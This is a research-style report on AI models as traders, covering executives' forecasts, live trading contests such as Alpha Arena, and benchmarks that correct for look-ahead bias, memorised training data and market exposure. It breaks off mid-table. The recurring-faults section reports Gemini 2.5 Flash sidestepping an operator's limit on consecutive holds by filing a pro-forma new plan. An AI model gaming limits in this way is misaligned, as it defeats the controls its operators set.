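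Marc Khoury of Hudson River Trading, another firm that trades mostly by computer, told Blockworks about a more practical obstacle. He said large language models are good at predicting prices one minute ahead, but too slow for the firm to profit from their predictions. If a model takes 50 seconds to forecast the price a minute from now, the firm has only ten seconds left to trade on the forecast, and faster rivals may already have moved the price. Khoury's job is largely to find the best compromise between accuracy and speed. Blockworks seems to use "LLM" loosely, to include models that firms train on their own market data, so his remark may not apply to an ordinary chatbot. Unlike Minsky's objections, this obstacle should shrink as hardware gets faster, though rivals will have the faster hardware too.

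### Ken Griffin from 2024 to 2026

Ken Griffin, the founder and chief executive of the hedge fund Citadel, has spoken about AI more often than Minsky and has changed his position. In July 2024, he told the firm's new interns that he was not convinced tools like ChatGPT would become more valuable within three years than the graduates he was hiring, according to *Ken Griffin is hitting pause on the AI hype* (Hetzner, 2024). He said machine learning does better where conditions are consistent, and gave the example of self-driving cars, which struggle in rare traffic situations.

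Two weeks earlier Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had been more optimistic, expecting models with "PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks" within a couple of years.

In early October 2025 Griffin gave a much longer period. Benzinga's *Ken Griffin Warns AI Boom Could Take Decades, Not Years* (2025) reports him saying that AI's promise might take 20 or 30 years to play out. He was talking about the effect on the whole economy and about which AI companies would survive, so this is not an estimate for trading. He spoke more directly about investing the following week, at a private conference for investors. Bloomberg's *Griffin Says GenAI Fails to Help Hedge Funds Beat Markets* (2025) reports that, according to people who were there, he said generative AI raises productivity but "for uncovering alpha it just falls short". Alpha is the return above the market's that clients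 pay hedge funds to find.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Griffin about Anthropic head Dario Amodei's prediction that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Griffin did not endorse it, and said that AI companies had to promise to change the world to get people to spend $500 billion a year on data centres. According to *Citadel's CEO on the AI boom* (2026), he also described an AI-written report that seemed insightful at the top and turned into "garbage" further down.

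*Billionaire Ken Griffin used to dismiss AI as 'garbage'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) treats "garbage" as Griffin's verdict on AI in general, which probably exaggerates how much he later changed his mind. Griffin had also said in January that AI would transform call centres and software development. But by early May he was talking about Citadel's own research. He said at Stanford's business school that AI agents were doing work in hours or days that used to take people with master's degrees and doctorates in finance weeks or months. He had gone home one Friday "fairly depressed" about what this would mean for society. He said the gains in software engineering were much smaller, at 15% to 25%.

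### The system that reproduces finance papers

Griffin explained what had changed his mind in a talk at a Goldman Sachs event on June 2, which Lichtenberg (2026) reported in July in *Ken Griffin says everyone is misinterpreting the AI revolution*. Citadel's researchers regularly reproduce academic papers to find out whether a published pattern still holds, for example that companies outperform after buying back their own shares. A researcher reads the paper, repeats its method, confirms the published numbers, and then tests the pattern on data the paper did not use. One of Griffin's staff built an agent system that does all of this.

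Griffin estimates that a person needs six to eight weeks for one paper. The system needs two to three hours, which makes it 80 to 160 times as fast, assuming a 40-hour working week. Griffin later put the human time at four to six weeks, which would make the system 50 to 120 times as fast. Neither range includes the time people spend checking the system's work, and Lichtenberg's article gives no error rate or number of papers.

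Respondents to Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey expected AI to need another 12 years to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper. Finance papers are probably easier to replicate, because many need only a statistical calculation on existing data. Even so, Citadel's system suggests that the forecast was too late. Murati's forecast from two years earlier looks better, since Griffin called the work "a master's or PhD-level job". NDTV's *What Takes PhDs Two Months, AI Is Doing In 2 Hours* also includes the quotation.

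Griffin's remark about alpha in October 2025 is compatible with his account of the system in June 2026, because he did not say that the system had found a profitable trade. A reproduction of a paper is easier to check than a new pattern, because the paper already contains the answer. Other firms can read the same paper, and McLean and Pontiff found that returns from such patterns fall after publication. The Deep Dive's *Citadel’s Ken Griffin Recasts AI Risk Inside High Finance* similarly says that AI may cut the cost of looking for alpha before anyone shows that it can find alpha by itself.

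A faster search could still be very valuable. If one published pattern in 50 is worth trading, a researcher who spends seven weeks on each will need nearly seven years to test all 50, while the system will need about five days. But the system will also produce more false discoveries. If it tests 1,000 worthless patterns, more than 20 will probably reach a t-statistic of 2 by luck, and somebody has to recognise them before the firm trades on them.

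Griffin said in June that Citadel had not cut any jobs because of the system, since its staff had plenty of other problems to work on. His most recent account comes from an October 20, 2026 interview, reported in Financial Express' *AI bubble ‘almost certain’* (2026). He said that human researchers still generated most of Citadel's returns, and that AI could "shed some light" on a subject but a person put the overall story together.

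### The opinions by date

| Speaker | Date | What AI would have to do | Expected date or current view | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Autumn 2023 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 | None reported |
| The same survey | Autumn 2023 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2116 | None reported |
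| Mira Murati, OpenAI | June 2024 | Specific tasks at PhD level | Within a couple of years | Rapid improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
| Ken Griffin, Citadel | July 2024 | Be worth more than top graduates | Doubtful within three years | Models struggle with rare situations |
| Participants in a forecasting survey | 2025 | Every cognitive task, better than people | Median of 2030 | None reported |
| Ken Griffin | October 2025 | Fulfil AI's promise for the economy | Perhaps 20 or 30 years | The early internet also took time to sort winners from losers |
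| Ken Griffin | October 2025 | Find alpha | "Falls short" | It had not replaced Citadel's research |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | By January 2026 | Replace half of entry-level white-collar jobs | Possibly within five years | None reported |
| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | Outperform leading professionals in all non-physical jobs | Median of 2050, if it happens before 2100 | None reported |
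| Ron Minsky, Jane Street | 2026 | The whole of trading | No date, but as hard as AGI | Any fact can affect a price |
| Marc Khoury, Hudson River Trading | 2026 | Profit from one-minute forecasts by large language models | Not yet | The models are too slow |
| Ken Griffin | June 2026 | Reproduce and test finance papers | Already happening | Citadel's own system |
| Ken Griffin | October 2026 | Generate most of a hedge fund's returns | Not yet | People still put the research together |

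Of the three finance professionals, only Griffin gave a number of years, and neither of his numbers is a forecast of when AI will match a skilled trader. Murati and Amodei gave shorter periods, but they were not talking about trading in particular.

### How much depends on the word "trading"

In an October 2026 interview, Griffin called trading the most automated part of Citadel's business but credited people with most of the firm's returns. These statements are consistent because he uses "trading" to mean turning research findings into positions. Minsky also uses the word for working out what an asset is worth, which Griffin calls research. This difference in definition makes the two firms seem to disagree more than they do when Citadel is said to have automated trading and Jane Street to consider it as hard as AGI.

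Much of the disagreement would disappear if both men used the same definition. Both firms leave much of their order placement to machines but still rely on people for some decisions about what to buy and why. Griffin's 2024 example of the self-driving car also resembles Minsky's point about volatile days, since both men expect models to fail in conditions the models have rarely encountered.

It remains unclear whether people have a lasting advantage in rare conditions. A trader with 20 years' experience has lived through only a few large crises, so personal experience can't fully explain any advantage. People can also reason from history and from what they know about banks, governments and other traders. A price model doesn't include this knowledge, but a language model has been trained on many accounts of past crises, so it may handle a new one better than the price models Minsky's firm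 has used for years. Nobody can be sure until such a model has traded through a few crises.

Another question is whether the remaining human work resembles the work that AI has already taken over. Computer scientists used to say about translation roughly what Minsky says about trading, because the right translation of an ambiguous sentence can depend on any fact about the world. Griffin now gives English-to-German translation as an example of a job that AI can do. The comparison gives some support to an earlier date for trading, but it is limited because a trading idea, unlike a translation, gets worse when a competitor buys the same software.

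Griffin expects competition to become harder. He said in October that his firm was losing the competitive advantages that had protected it. He also expects the high cost of using AI to protect some companies from competition, according to Goldman Sachs' *Citadel's Ken Griffin on AI, US-China Tensions, and US Data Centers* (2026). The relative strength of these two effects will help determine who profits from AI research in finance, but it has less bearing on when AI can do the research.

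### What the speakers stand to gain

Jane Street needs to hire people who could also work at an AI laboratory, so it has good reason to describe trading as a problem that contains all the others and to tell candidates that human judgement will still matter after they join. Its introduction to the Minsky interview lists hiring as one of the subjects, and the summary covers available jobs from machine-learning researcher to hardware engineer. Minsky's argument may still be correct, but he would have had a reason to make it even if he thought that machines would take over within ten years.

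Griffin has to persuade both recruits and clients. He made his doubtful remarks in July 2024 to interns starting careers at his firm, and his remarks about alpha in October 2025 to investors. If anyone could buy a model that found alpha, clients would have less reason to pay Citadel's fees. His praise of the paper-reproduction system may also help the firm by making it look technically advanced, and his statement that no jobs had been lost would reassure the staff who have to use the system.

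The companies that build AI have the opposite incentive. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models and need enormous sums to train the next ones, so forecasts of rapid automation help them find customers and investors. Griffin made this accusation at Davos. But an incentive to exaggerate does not make a forecast wrong, and by Griffin's own later account, Murati's forecast was closer to what happened than his scepticism was.

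Survey respondents have less to gain from any particular answer. But they choose whether to respond, which can skew the results, and most of them know little about markets. A researcher who builds image models can judge how quickly AI is improving but may never have heard of adverse selection.

Griffin's admission that AI threatens his own advantages deserves more weight than most of these statements because it could discourage clients and recruits from choosing Citadel. His claim that people still generate most of the firm's returns serves its interests and needs supporting figures, such as the share of profits from trades that no person proposed or approved.

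## Letting AI models trade in live markets

Live arenas are public contests in which AI models trade current markets, so outsiders can check the results, unlike Griffin's account of who earns Citadel's returns. The best known is Alpha Arena, which the American start-up Nof1 launched in October 2025. Most of the models in it have lost money, but the contests are short and give the models much less to work with than a professional trader has.

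### How a live arena works

Throughout the contest, a program repeatedly sends the model a prompt with current prices and the state of its account, then turns the answer into an order. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes this cycle in Alpha Arena's first season. Every two to three minutes, each model received recent prices and trading volumes for six cryptocurrencies, standard indicators such as moving averages, and a list of its open positions. It received no news and no history of its earlier decisions. It could buy, sell short, hold or close a position. To open one, it had to choose its size and how much to borrow, give a confidence score between 0 and 1, and set one price for taking the profit and another for cutting the loss.

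The models traded perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire, on the cryptocurrency exchange Hyperliquid. Other traders filled their orders, and the exchange charged fees. The models could use leverage, borrowing to take positions worth up to 20 times the money they put up. At 20 times, a 5% move in the wrong direction wipes out that money. The leaderboard ranked the models by profit, which rewards risk-taking, though each prompt also included the model's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk.

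One trade by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the cycle. On the morning of October 19, 2025, with its account worth $10,259, the model bought 0.62 bitcoin at about $108,000 per bitcoin. The position was worth about $67,000, more than six times the account. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes, the program prompted the model 443 times, and the model kept the position each time. Bitcoin then reached the model's target of $111,000, and the position closed automatically. The price had risen less than 3%, but the trade earned about $1,840 before fees, or 18% of the account.

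Traders usually test a strategy with a backtest, which replays past markets and records what the strategy would have earned. This works badly for language models because their training data may include what happened next. A Bloomberg story that Business Standard carried in May 2026 gives the example of asking a model in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020, when its training data already covers that month. This error, called look-ahead bias, arises whenever a test lets the trader use information that did not exist at the moment of decision. Live trading prevents it because the outcome has not happened yet when the model trades, so it cannot be in the training data. But testing a model over a year of live trading takes a full year, and nobody can rerun the same period to see whether the model would make the same trades again.

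### Alpha Arena's two seasons

In the first season, from October 18 to November 3, 2025, six models each traded $10,000 of real money. Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese retrospective, gives the final returns. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gained 22.3% and DeepSeek V3.1 gained 4.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 30.8%, xAI's Grok 4 lost 45.3%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 56.7% and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost 62.7%. The six models together lost 28% of their money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports slightly different results, based on balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, shared at the close. In those balances, Claude lost 42% and Gemini finished ahead of Grok, but the two winners and the biggest loser were the same.

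The ranking depended heavily on the closing date. Claude's account was up 23% on October 20, shortly before its big bitcoin trade closed. About a week before the end, Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated a strategy that traded the same coins at random, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. A week before the end, random trading did as well as the best model in about 10% of cases. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would match the best model is 47%. Then the market turned, and by the end Ross found no model that had done better than chance.

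Nof1 moved to American technology stocks for Season 1.5, which ran from November 20 to December 3, 2025. The models traded contracts that followed the prices of Tesla, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Palantir and the Nasdaq-100 index. Eight models took part in four simultaneous contests, and each received $10,000 per contest, or $320,000 in all. In the first contest the models also received news and company data, according to the student paper *Emergent Behavior in Constrained and Unconstrained Financial Environments*. In the second they had to cut losses strictly, in the third they could see their rivals' account values and rankings, and in the fourth they had looser limits on leverage.

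Only six of the 32 accounts made money, and the whole portfolio lost about a third of its value. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% in the contest where it could see its rivals' results and 12.1% across all four contests, which implies an average of less than 5% in the other three. The website Aigazine reported that, soon after the close, GPT-5.1 was down about 11%, Kimi K2 Thinking 36%, and Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.1 about 40% each. The last two were the only models that had made money in the first season.

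Grok made 158 trades in the contest it won, while Qwen made 1,418 under the same prompt. At a hypothetical cost of 0.05% of the account per trade, 158 trades would use up about 8% of the money and 1,418 would use up 51%, before any trading gains or losses. Sina cautions that nobody can tell whether Grok traded less because it saw its rivals' results or because of market conditions.

### Whether better models make better traders

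HKU Business School at the University of Hong Kong ran a longer contest with newer models, mainly in currencies. The school's announcement, *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026), reports that ten models started with $100,000 each in April 2026 and traded for six weeks. All had the same tools and leverage settings and could trade major currency pairs, precious metals and the S&P index. Qwen3.5 Plus gained 9.9%, and Kimi K2.5 and ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite also did well. GPT-5.4 and Zhipu's GLM roughly broke even. Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax had substantial losses, and DeepSeek V3.2 came last, losing 15.1%. The order at the top is a little uncertain because one passage of the announcement lists Kimi as having the strongest return, which contradicts the rest.

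These results did not match the school's earlier rankings of how well models reason. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) found a similar mismatch with 21 models over 50 trading days, from August 18 to October 24, 2025. Each model managed two simulated portfolios, one of 15 large American stocks and cash, and one of ten contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events. The model received prices, news and its own recent history, and divided its money among the available assets, but could not sell short.

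All 21 models made money in stocks, from 1.8% for Qwen3-235B-Thinking to 6.3% for GPT-4.1. The most likely reason is a rising market, since the models could only hold shares or cash. The simulation also deducted no trading costs. On Polymarket, only four models made money. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gained 20.5%, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking lost 57.6%.

Yu and colleagues compared the returns with each model's score on LMArena, a ranking based on which answers people prefer. The rank correlation was 0.05 in stocks and −0.38 on Polymarket, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the rankings match exactly. With 21 models, chance alone could fairly easily produce −0.38. These figures are weak evidence that general ability is useless for trading, because 50-day returns depend so much on luck that they would correlate poorly with almost anything, including real trading skill.

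To test whether the models were just guessing, Yu and colleagues also replaced each day's portfolio with the one the model had chosen some days earlier. If the models were responding usefully to new information, the old portfolios should have earned less. On Polymarket, they earned about 2% less. In stocks, a two-day delay slightly improved returns, so there is little sign that the models gained by reacting quickly to each day's news.

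### The model and its scaffold

Within each of these contests, every model used the same scaffold, so the results can't show how much the scaffold matters. *When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) combined five models with four scaffolds in its Agent Market Arena. From August 1 to September 30, 2025, the agents made one simulated trading decision a day on Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, Bitcoin and Ethereum. Among the scaffolds, InvestorAgent was a single agent with a memory of past trades. TradeAgent split the work among several analysts, all played by the model, who debated before a trader decided. HedgeFundAgent imitated a team of famous investors under a manager, and DeepFundAgent drew on news, price indicators and its past portfolios.

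Qian and colleagues concluded that the scaffold affected results more than the model did. With GPT-4.1 trading Tesla, the InvestorAgent scaffold gained 40.8% and the TradeAgent scaffold lost 38.7%. Swapping the model inside InvestorAgent changed its Tesla return by at most 30 percentage points.

The pattern has exceptions. Inside TradeAgent, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.0 Flash turned a 38.7% loss on Tesla into a 21.9% gain. HedgeFundAgent's return on each asset was identical with all five models, including a 29.15% loss on Tesla. Qian and colleagues attribute this stability to the many sub-agents whose views HedgeFundAgent combines, but averaging would rarely give results identical to two decimal places. It seems more likely that the model had almost no influence over this scaffold's trades, which makes models look less important in the overall comparison.

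They also concluded that the agents consistently beat buying and holding, but their results do not support this. Tesla's shares rose 46.9%, more than any of the 20 combinations of agent and model earned from trading them. Holding Bitcoin beat 18 of the 20. On BioMarin, whose shares fell 6.9%, 16 combinations beat holding. InvestorAgent with GPT-4.1 had a slightly higher Sharpe ratio on Tesla than holding the shares (6.47 against 6.00), but a gap that small is meaningless over two months.

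| Contest | Dates | Models | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, cryptocurrencies | October 18 – November 3, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Qwen3-Max | −63% to +22% |
| Alpha Arena, technology stocks | November 20 – December 3, 2025 | Eight, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.20, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3-Max | 6 of 32 accounts profitable, best +35% |
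| Hong Kong | Six weeks from April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1 Fast, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax, Qwen3.5 Plus, Seed-2.0-Lite | −15% to +10% |
| LiveTradeBench | August 18 – October 24, 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1; DeepSeek V3.1 and R1; Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro; GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and o3; Grok 3 and 4; Kimi K2; Llama 3.3 70B, 4 Scout and 4 Maverick; Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking | Stocks: +2% to +6%. Polymarket: −58% to +21% |
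| Agent Market Arena | August 1 – September 30, 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | −39% to +41% on a single asset |

### Recurring faults

Overtrading is the easiest fault to measure. In Nof1's trial runs before the first season, the models took many tiny profits that fees wiped out. Nof1 rewrote the prompt to require an exit plan and encourage fewer, larger trades, but Gemini 2.5 Pro still made 238 trades in the season, compared with 38 for Claude, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*. In Hong Kong, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview each made more than 1,000 trades, and two of the three were among the biggest losers.

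Asking a model for a decision every few minutes makes overtrading more likely. Claude kept its bitcoin position through 443 consecutive checks. A model with a 0.5% chance of closing the position at each check would have had an 11% chance of keeping it open through all 443. A person who checks a position twice a day has far fewer opportunities to abandon a good plan.

Position sizes varied widely and had little relation to the quality of the trade. In the first season, Qwen3-Max often took positions several times as large as those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen3-Max also reported the highest confidence and GPT-5 the lowest, but Nof1 found that confidence seemed unrelated to results. In Claude's bitcoin trade, a price drop of only 1.5% would have reached the model's exit point and lost about 10% of the account.

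The models also timed trades badly. Azhang argues that they can find the relevant facts, such as analysts' ratings, trades by company insiders and changes in investors' mood, but can't weigh them properly. On September 28, 2025, the agents that Qian and colleagues studied misjudged Bitcoin together. Investors had been withdrawing money from Bitcoin funds, which seemed a good reason to bet on a fall, but the price suddenly rose.

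Finally, the models were inconsistent, and small changes in wording could change what they did. Early versions of Nof1's prompt listed prices from newest to oldest. Several models read them in the opposite order, even though the prompt explained the order, and mistook rising prices for falling ones. Some became indecisive when the prompt used "free collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing. A small Qwen model bought at 4,463.70 and planned to take a profit of 0.5%, but wrote down a target of 4,477.47, only 0.3% higher. It later noticed the mismatch, hesitated and kept the position instead of taking its profit. In another trial, Nof1 let Gemini 2.5 Flash hold a position no more than three times in a row. The model got around the limit by filing a new trading plan as a formality and then holding again.

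Some of these faults are easy to fix. Listing prices from oldest to newest removed the reading error at once, and a program can limit the number of trades or the size of a position. It is harder to see how a simple rule could teach a model which news matters most.

### Testing the model without a trader's tools

Azhang doesn't dispute the poor results, but attributes them partly to the conditions. ForkLog quotes him as saying that Nof1 deliberately made the first season hard by giving the language models only long series of numbers, which they handle badly. He told Bloomberg that models "can't really make money by themselves" and need sophisticated software and data to have a chance. Jim Moran, who writes the finance and AI blog Flat Circle, also expects the same agents to do better inside a leading hedge fund, where they would have private research and better execution of their orders.

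A human trader would probably also struggle under the first season's rules, which gave the models a table of numbers and had them make a decision every three minutes. None of these contests included people, so the models' losses do not show that a professional would have done better under those rules.

More information did not obviously help. Nof1 added news and company data in Season 1.5, and most accounts lost money, though the market and the models had also changed, so the seasons can't be compared cleanly. The evidence that better tools help is stronger for a narrower task, predicting the direction of earnings estimates. Intelligent Alpha, a firm with a fund run by language models, gives ten models company filings, analysts' forecasts, transcripts of managers' calls with investors, economic data and up to ten web searches. ChatGPT's predictions were correct 68% of the time in the fourth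 quarter of 2025, the best result so far, although a correct forecast makes no money if the share price already reflects it.

Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that models can't have learned the best trading methods from their training data because trading firms keep those methods secret. He also expects anyone who builds a successful agent to keep quiet about it. If he is right, public arenas will continue to show mostly failures for some time after private agents start making money. But public arenas would also show mostly failures if no successful private agents existed, and Izydorczyk has seen no trading agent with a lasting edge.

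Azhang and Intelligent Alpha also have a commercial interest in the idea that models need better tools. Nof1 plans to sell a system that lets ordinary investors build their own trading agents, and Intelligent Alpha manages money with language models.

### What a few weeks can show

Contests as short as Alpha Arena's first season, which lasted 17 days, cannot establish skill. A trader would have needed an annual Sharpe ratio above 9 to reach a t-statistic of 2 in that time. Each of the 11 arenas that Moran's blog tracked had at least one profitable model, but a contest with several entrants will usually produce a lucky winner.

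The median model made money in only two of Moran's 11 arenas. In Season 1.5, only six of 32 accounts made a profit. If each account had independently had an even chance of a profit, the probability of six or fewer doing so would have been about 1 in 3,700. The true odds are less extreme, because the models traded the same few stocks over the same two weeks and could all have been wrong together. Even so, the losses and the number of trades make it hard to believe that these models, with these scaffolds, were ready to manage money alone. Each account also produces thousands of decisions in two weeks, which is enough to show how often a model trades and how it uses leverage.

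These conclusions apply to older models. The newest models in the table began trading in Hong Kong in April 2026, and the other contests all took place in 2025. Doug Clinton, who runs Intelligent Alpha, said models tend to get better at predicting earnings with each release, and their trading may improve in the same way.

Nof1 has not yet run a contest that could test this. According to Sina, Season 2 had not started as of late November 2026. Nof1 first planned to give the models web search, more data and more time to think. It now intends to focus on its own model, which would make the results harder to compare with earlier ones. It also plans to run longer contests and compare the results with simple strategies such as buying and holding, which would at least show whether a profit came from the agent's decisions or from a rising market.

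## Separating skill from luck, memory and market exposure

Live contests have been too short to show skill. Backtests can cover several years, and researchers can repeat them for every new model, but a profit may come from news the model received too early, its memory of the period, a rising market or luck. Two benchmarks from 2026 are designed to remove these causes. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, May 2026) introduced KTD-Fin, in which agents trade shares in large Chinese companies. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, November 2026) introduced rta-bench-1, which replays the US stock market in 2020, 2022 and most of 2026.

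Evaluators have to remove errors in timing before they calculate alpha. A program that reads tomorrow's news earns a profit that market movements can't explain, so they would otherwise mistake the leak for skill.

### A headline at 16:05

American exchanges close at 16:00 New York time. Suppose a company's shares close at $100, and at 16:05 a headline reports that its profits beat forecasts. Buyers push the price up that evening. The shares open at $104 the next morning and close at $103.90.

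Many backtests match headlines to prices by date. In one example, the closing price is $100 and a headline appears five minutes later. Because both have the same date, the backtest buys at $100, sells a day later at $103.90 and records a gain of 3.9%. No real trader could have acted on the headline at that closing price. In rta-bench-1, the earliest available price is the next morning's $104, so the same trade loses 0.1% before costs.

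Wang measured this error by testing a simple trading rule on 2026 data. The rule bought a share for one day after a headline said the company had beaten forecasts or raised its outlook, and sold it short after a miss or a cut. It earned 32.0 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per trade when headlines were matched by date, but lost 6.7 when they were replayed by publication time. All of the apparent profit came from trades on the 178 headlines published after the market closed. Those trades earned 103.0 basis points each with date matching and lost 8.3 when the headlines were replayed correctly. The other trades lost about 16 basis points each even with date matching.

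Software can also accidentally show an agent future information, so rta-bench-1 tests for this. The test replays a model's recorded answers in copies of the market where every price and headline after a chosen day is random. If anything the agent saw up to that day changes, information has leaked. Wang planted 48 leaks, such as the next day's return in the prompt, and the test caught all of them when the chosen days were ones when the agent made decisions. With the software's original choice of days, it missed 12, all in 2026, because the agent made decisions only every fifth day and none of the chosen days was a decision day. A developer's claim that a backtest passed a look-ahead check is therefore weak evidence unless the check covered days when the agent made decisions.

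Even when a model understands news well, most of the profit from it disappears once a test counts only price moves that happen after the model could trade. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) gave three commercial models (d1-ultra, span-02 and drex-v2.0) the overnight news about S&P 500 companies at 09:15, fifteen minutes before the exchange opened, for January to July 2026. The models predicted how each share would react. The average daily rank correlation between their predictions and the share's move was 0.074 to 0.077 from the previous close to the open, but about zero from the open to the close. Some of the overnight move had already happened by 09:15, so even the positive correlations partly reflect price changes from before the models received the news.

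### What the model remembers

A language model's training data may also cover the test period. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it market data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. They had the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its training data ends, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a margin of error that includes zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had also memorized 2022 fairly well (0.52), but the small Llama 3.2 3B had memorized almost nothing (0.06).

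KTD-Fin deals with this by replacing each share's ticker, the short code that identifies it on an exchange, with an alias such as "asset_0006", and each date with a day number. When the agent looks up a share, the software translates the alias into the real ticker, fetches the data and translates the result back. Aliases stay the same within a run and change between runs. Returns and volatilities keep their real values, so the agent can still analyse them.

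Hiding the stocks' names changed the reasons the agents gave for their trades. One agent used Step-3.5-Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, where several of the benchmark's developers work. Although it received only prices and figures calculated from them, when it could see tickers it bought the distiller Kweichow Moutai partly for being the "liquor leader", and it justified buying a chip maker by citing a jump in its share price on a particular October day. When aliases replaced the tickers, it mentioned only returns, volatility and losses. In a variant with no price data, it traded when it could see the tickers and kept all its money in cash when it could not.

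Zhu and colleagues tested whether models could identify the shares behind the aliases. They gave ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, up to 200 samples of what an agent would see and asked for the share and the date. The best models named the right share in 3.0% of cases, against 0.3% for random guessing. With five guesses, the best reached 10.2%, against 1.4%. No model both included the right share in its five guesses and placed the date within seven trading days in more than 1.5% of cases. The disguise is therefore imperfect, but an agent would rarely know both which share it was trading and when, and it needs both to recall what happened next.

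Aliases work less well when the agent reads news. Dehkordi and colleagues removed names, people, dates and price moves from company news and asked models to pick the company from four in the same industry. Commercial models were right 62% to 74% of the time, against 28% for a guess based only on how much news each company usually gets. Choosing one of four is much easier than naming one of 300, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. But a news story may contain clues that a table of returns lacks, such as a drug approval or a number of shops that points to a single company. Showing d1-ultra the real names barely improved its predictions, so recognising the company did not obviously help it.

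Memory does not always produce profit. In rta-bench-1, agents that saw real names mostly just held more shares, and GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better with names than without them. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) used the same market data and found a clearer effect. Its agents decided whether to buy or sell short before 598 earnings announcements. With names visible, an agent using Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash earned 32.6 basis points per announcement before the model's cutoff and lost 25.5 after it.

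Part of that drop may reflect the market, since buying before every announcement also made money in 2020 and lost money in 2026. Comparing runs with and without names over the same announcements is safer. Names added 30.3 basis points before the cutoff and subtracted 22.0 after it, although chance could only barely explain the second figure. GPT-5.6 Luna, given only tickers and dates, correctly predicted the direction of 59.2% of announcements before its cutoff and 53.3% after. Over the whole sample, it did better this way than any agent that read headlines and other data.

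The cleanest evidence comes from events after every model's training cutoff. Wang scored 34 agent versions on 75 announcements from July 2026 onwards. One reached a t-statistic of 2, about as many as luck would produce.

### Removing market exposure

A profit that survives both checks may still come from holding shares while they rise. A factor regression estimates how much. The version in rta-bench-1 uses daily returns:

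R − C = α + b₁M + b₂S + b₃G + b₄W + e

- R is the agent's return that day, and C is the return on cash.
- M is the return of a fund that tracks the S&P 500, minus the return on cash.
- S is the return of small companies minus that of the S&P 500 fund.
- G is the return of the Nasdaq-100, an index with many fast-growing technology companies, minus that of the S&P 500 fund.
- W is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers.
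- b₁ to b₄ are the agent's exposures, which show how strongly its returns move with each factor.
- α is alpha, the average daily return that the exposures don't explain.
- e is the rest of that day's return, which averages zero.

The regression finds the values of α and the four exposures that fit the daily returns most closely. Suppose an agent earns 20% in a year, while the S&P 500 fund earns 14% and cash earns 4%. The agent seems to have beaten the market by six percentage points. The regression might explain its return like this (the invented figures ignore compounding):

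| Source of return | Factor's return | Agent's exposure | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 4% | | 4% |
| Market above cash | 10% | 1.0 | 10% |
| Small companies | −2% | 0.5 | −1% |
| Growth | 10% | 0.5 | 5% |
| Recent winners | 4% | 0.5 | 2% |
| Alpha | | | 0% |
| Total | | | 20% |

An investor could have earned the same 20% from a fixed mix of funds without evaluating any company. A regression on the market alone would have given an alpha of 6%.

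Leaning towards growth shares before they rise can be a skill, but one good year of a constant lean is a single bet. An agent that repeatedly changed its exposures at the right moments would be more convincing. The agents in rta-bench-1 changed theirs at the wrong moments in the crash of 2020. On average they had 69% of their money in shares at the peak on February 19, 14% at the bottom on March 23 and only 42% at the end of June, when much of the rebound was over.

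### Ten agents on Chinese shares

KTD-Fin calculates exposure differently, by comparing all the shares in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, each day. From this comparison it estimates how much each of nine styles, such as high volatility or strong recent returns, contributed to returns that day. It then splits each share's return into a part common to all shares, a part due to the share's styles and a remainder. An agent's selection alpha for the day is the sum of these remainders, each multiplied by the share's weight in the agent's portfolio.

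The ten agents could use tools to study prices but saw no names, dates or news. They traded from January 2024 to April 10, 2026, while the index returned 36.9%. Turnover in the table is the total of all purchases and sales in a year divided by the portfolio's value.

| Model | Total return | Common part | Style part | Selection alpha | Yearly turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0% | +16.6% | +0.2% | 32 |
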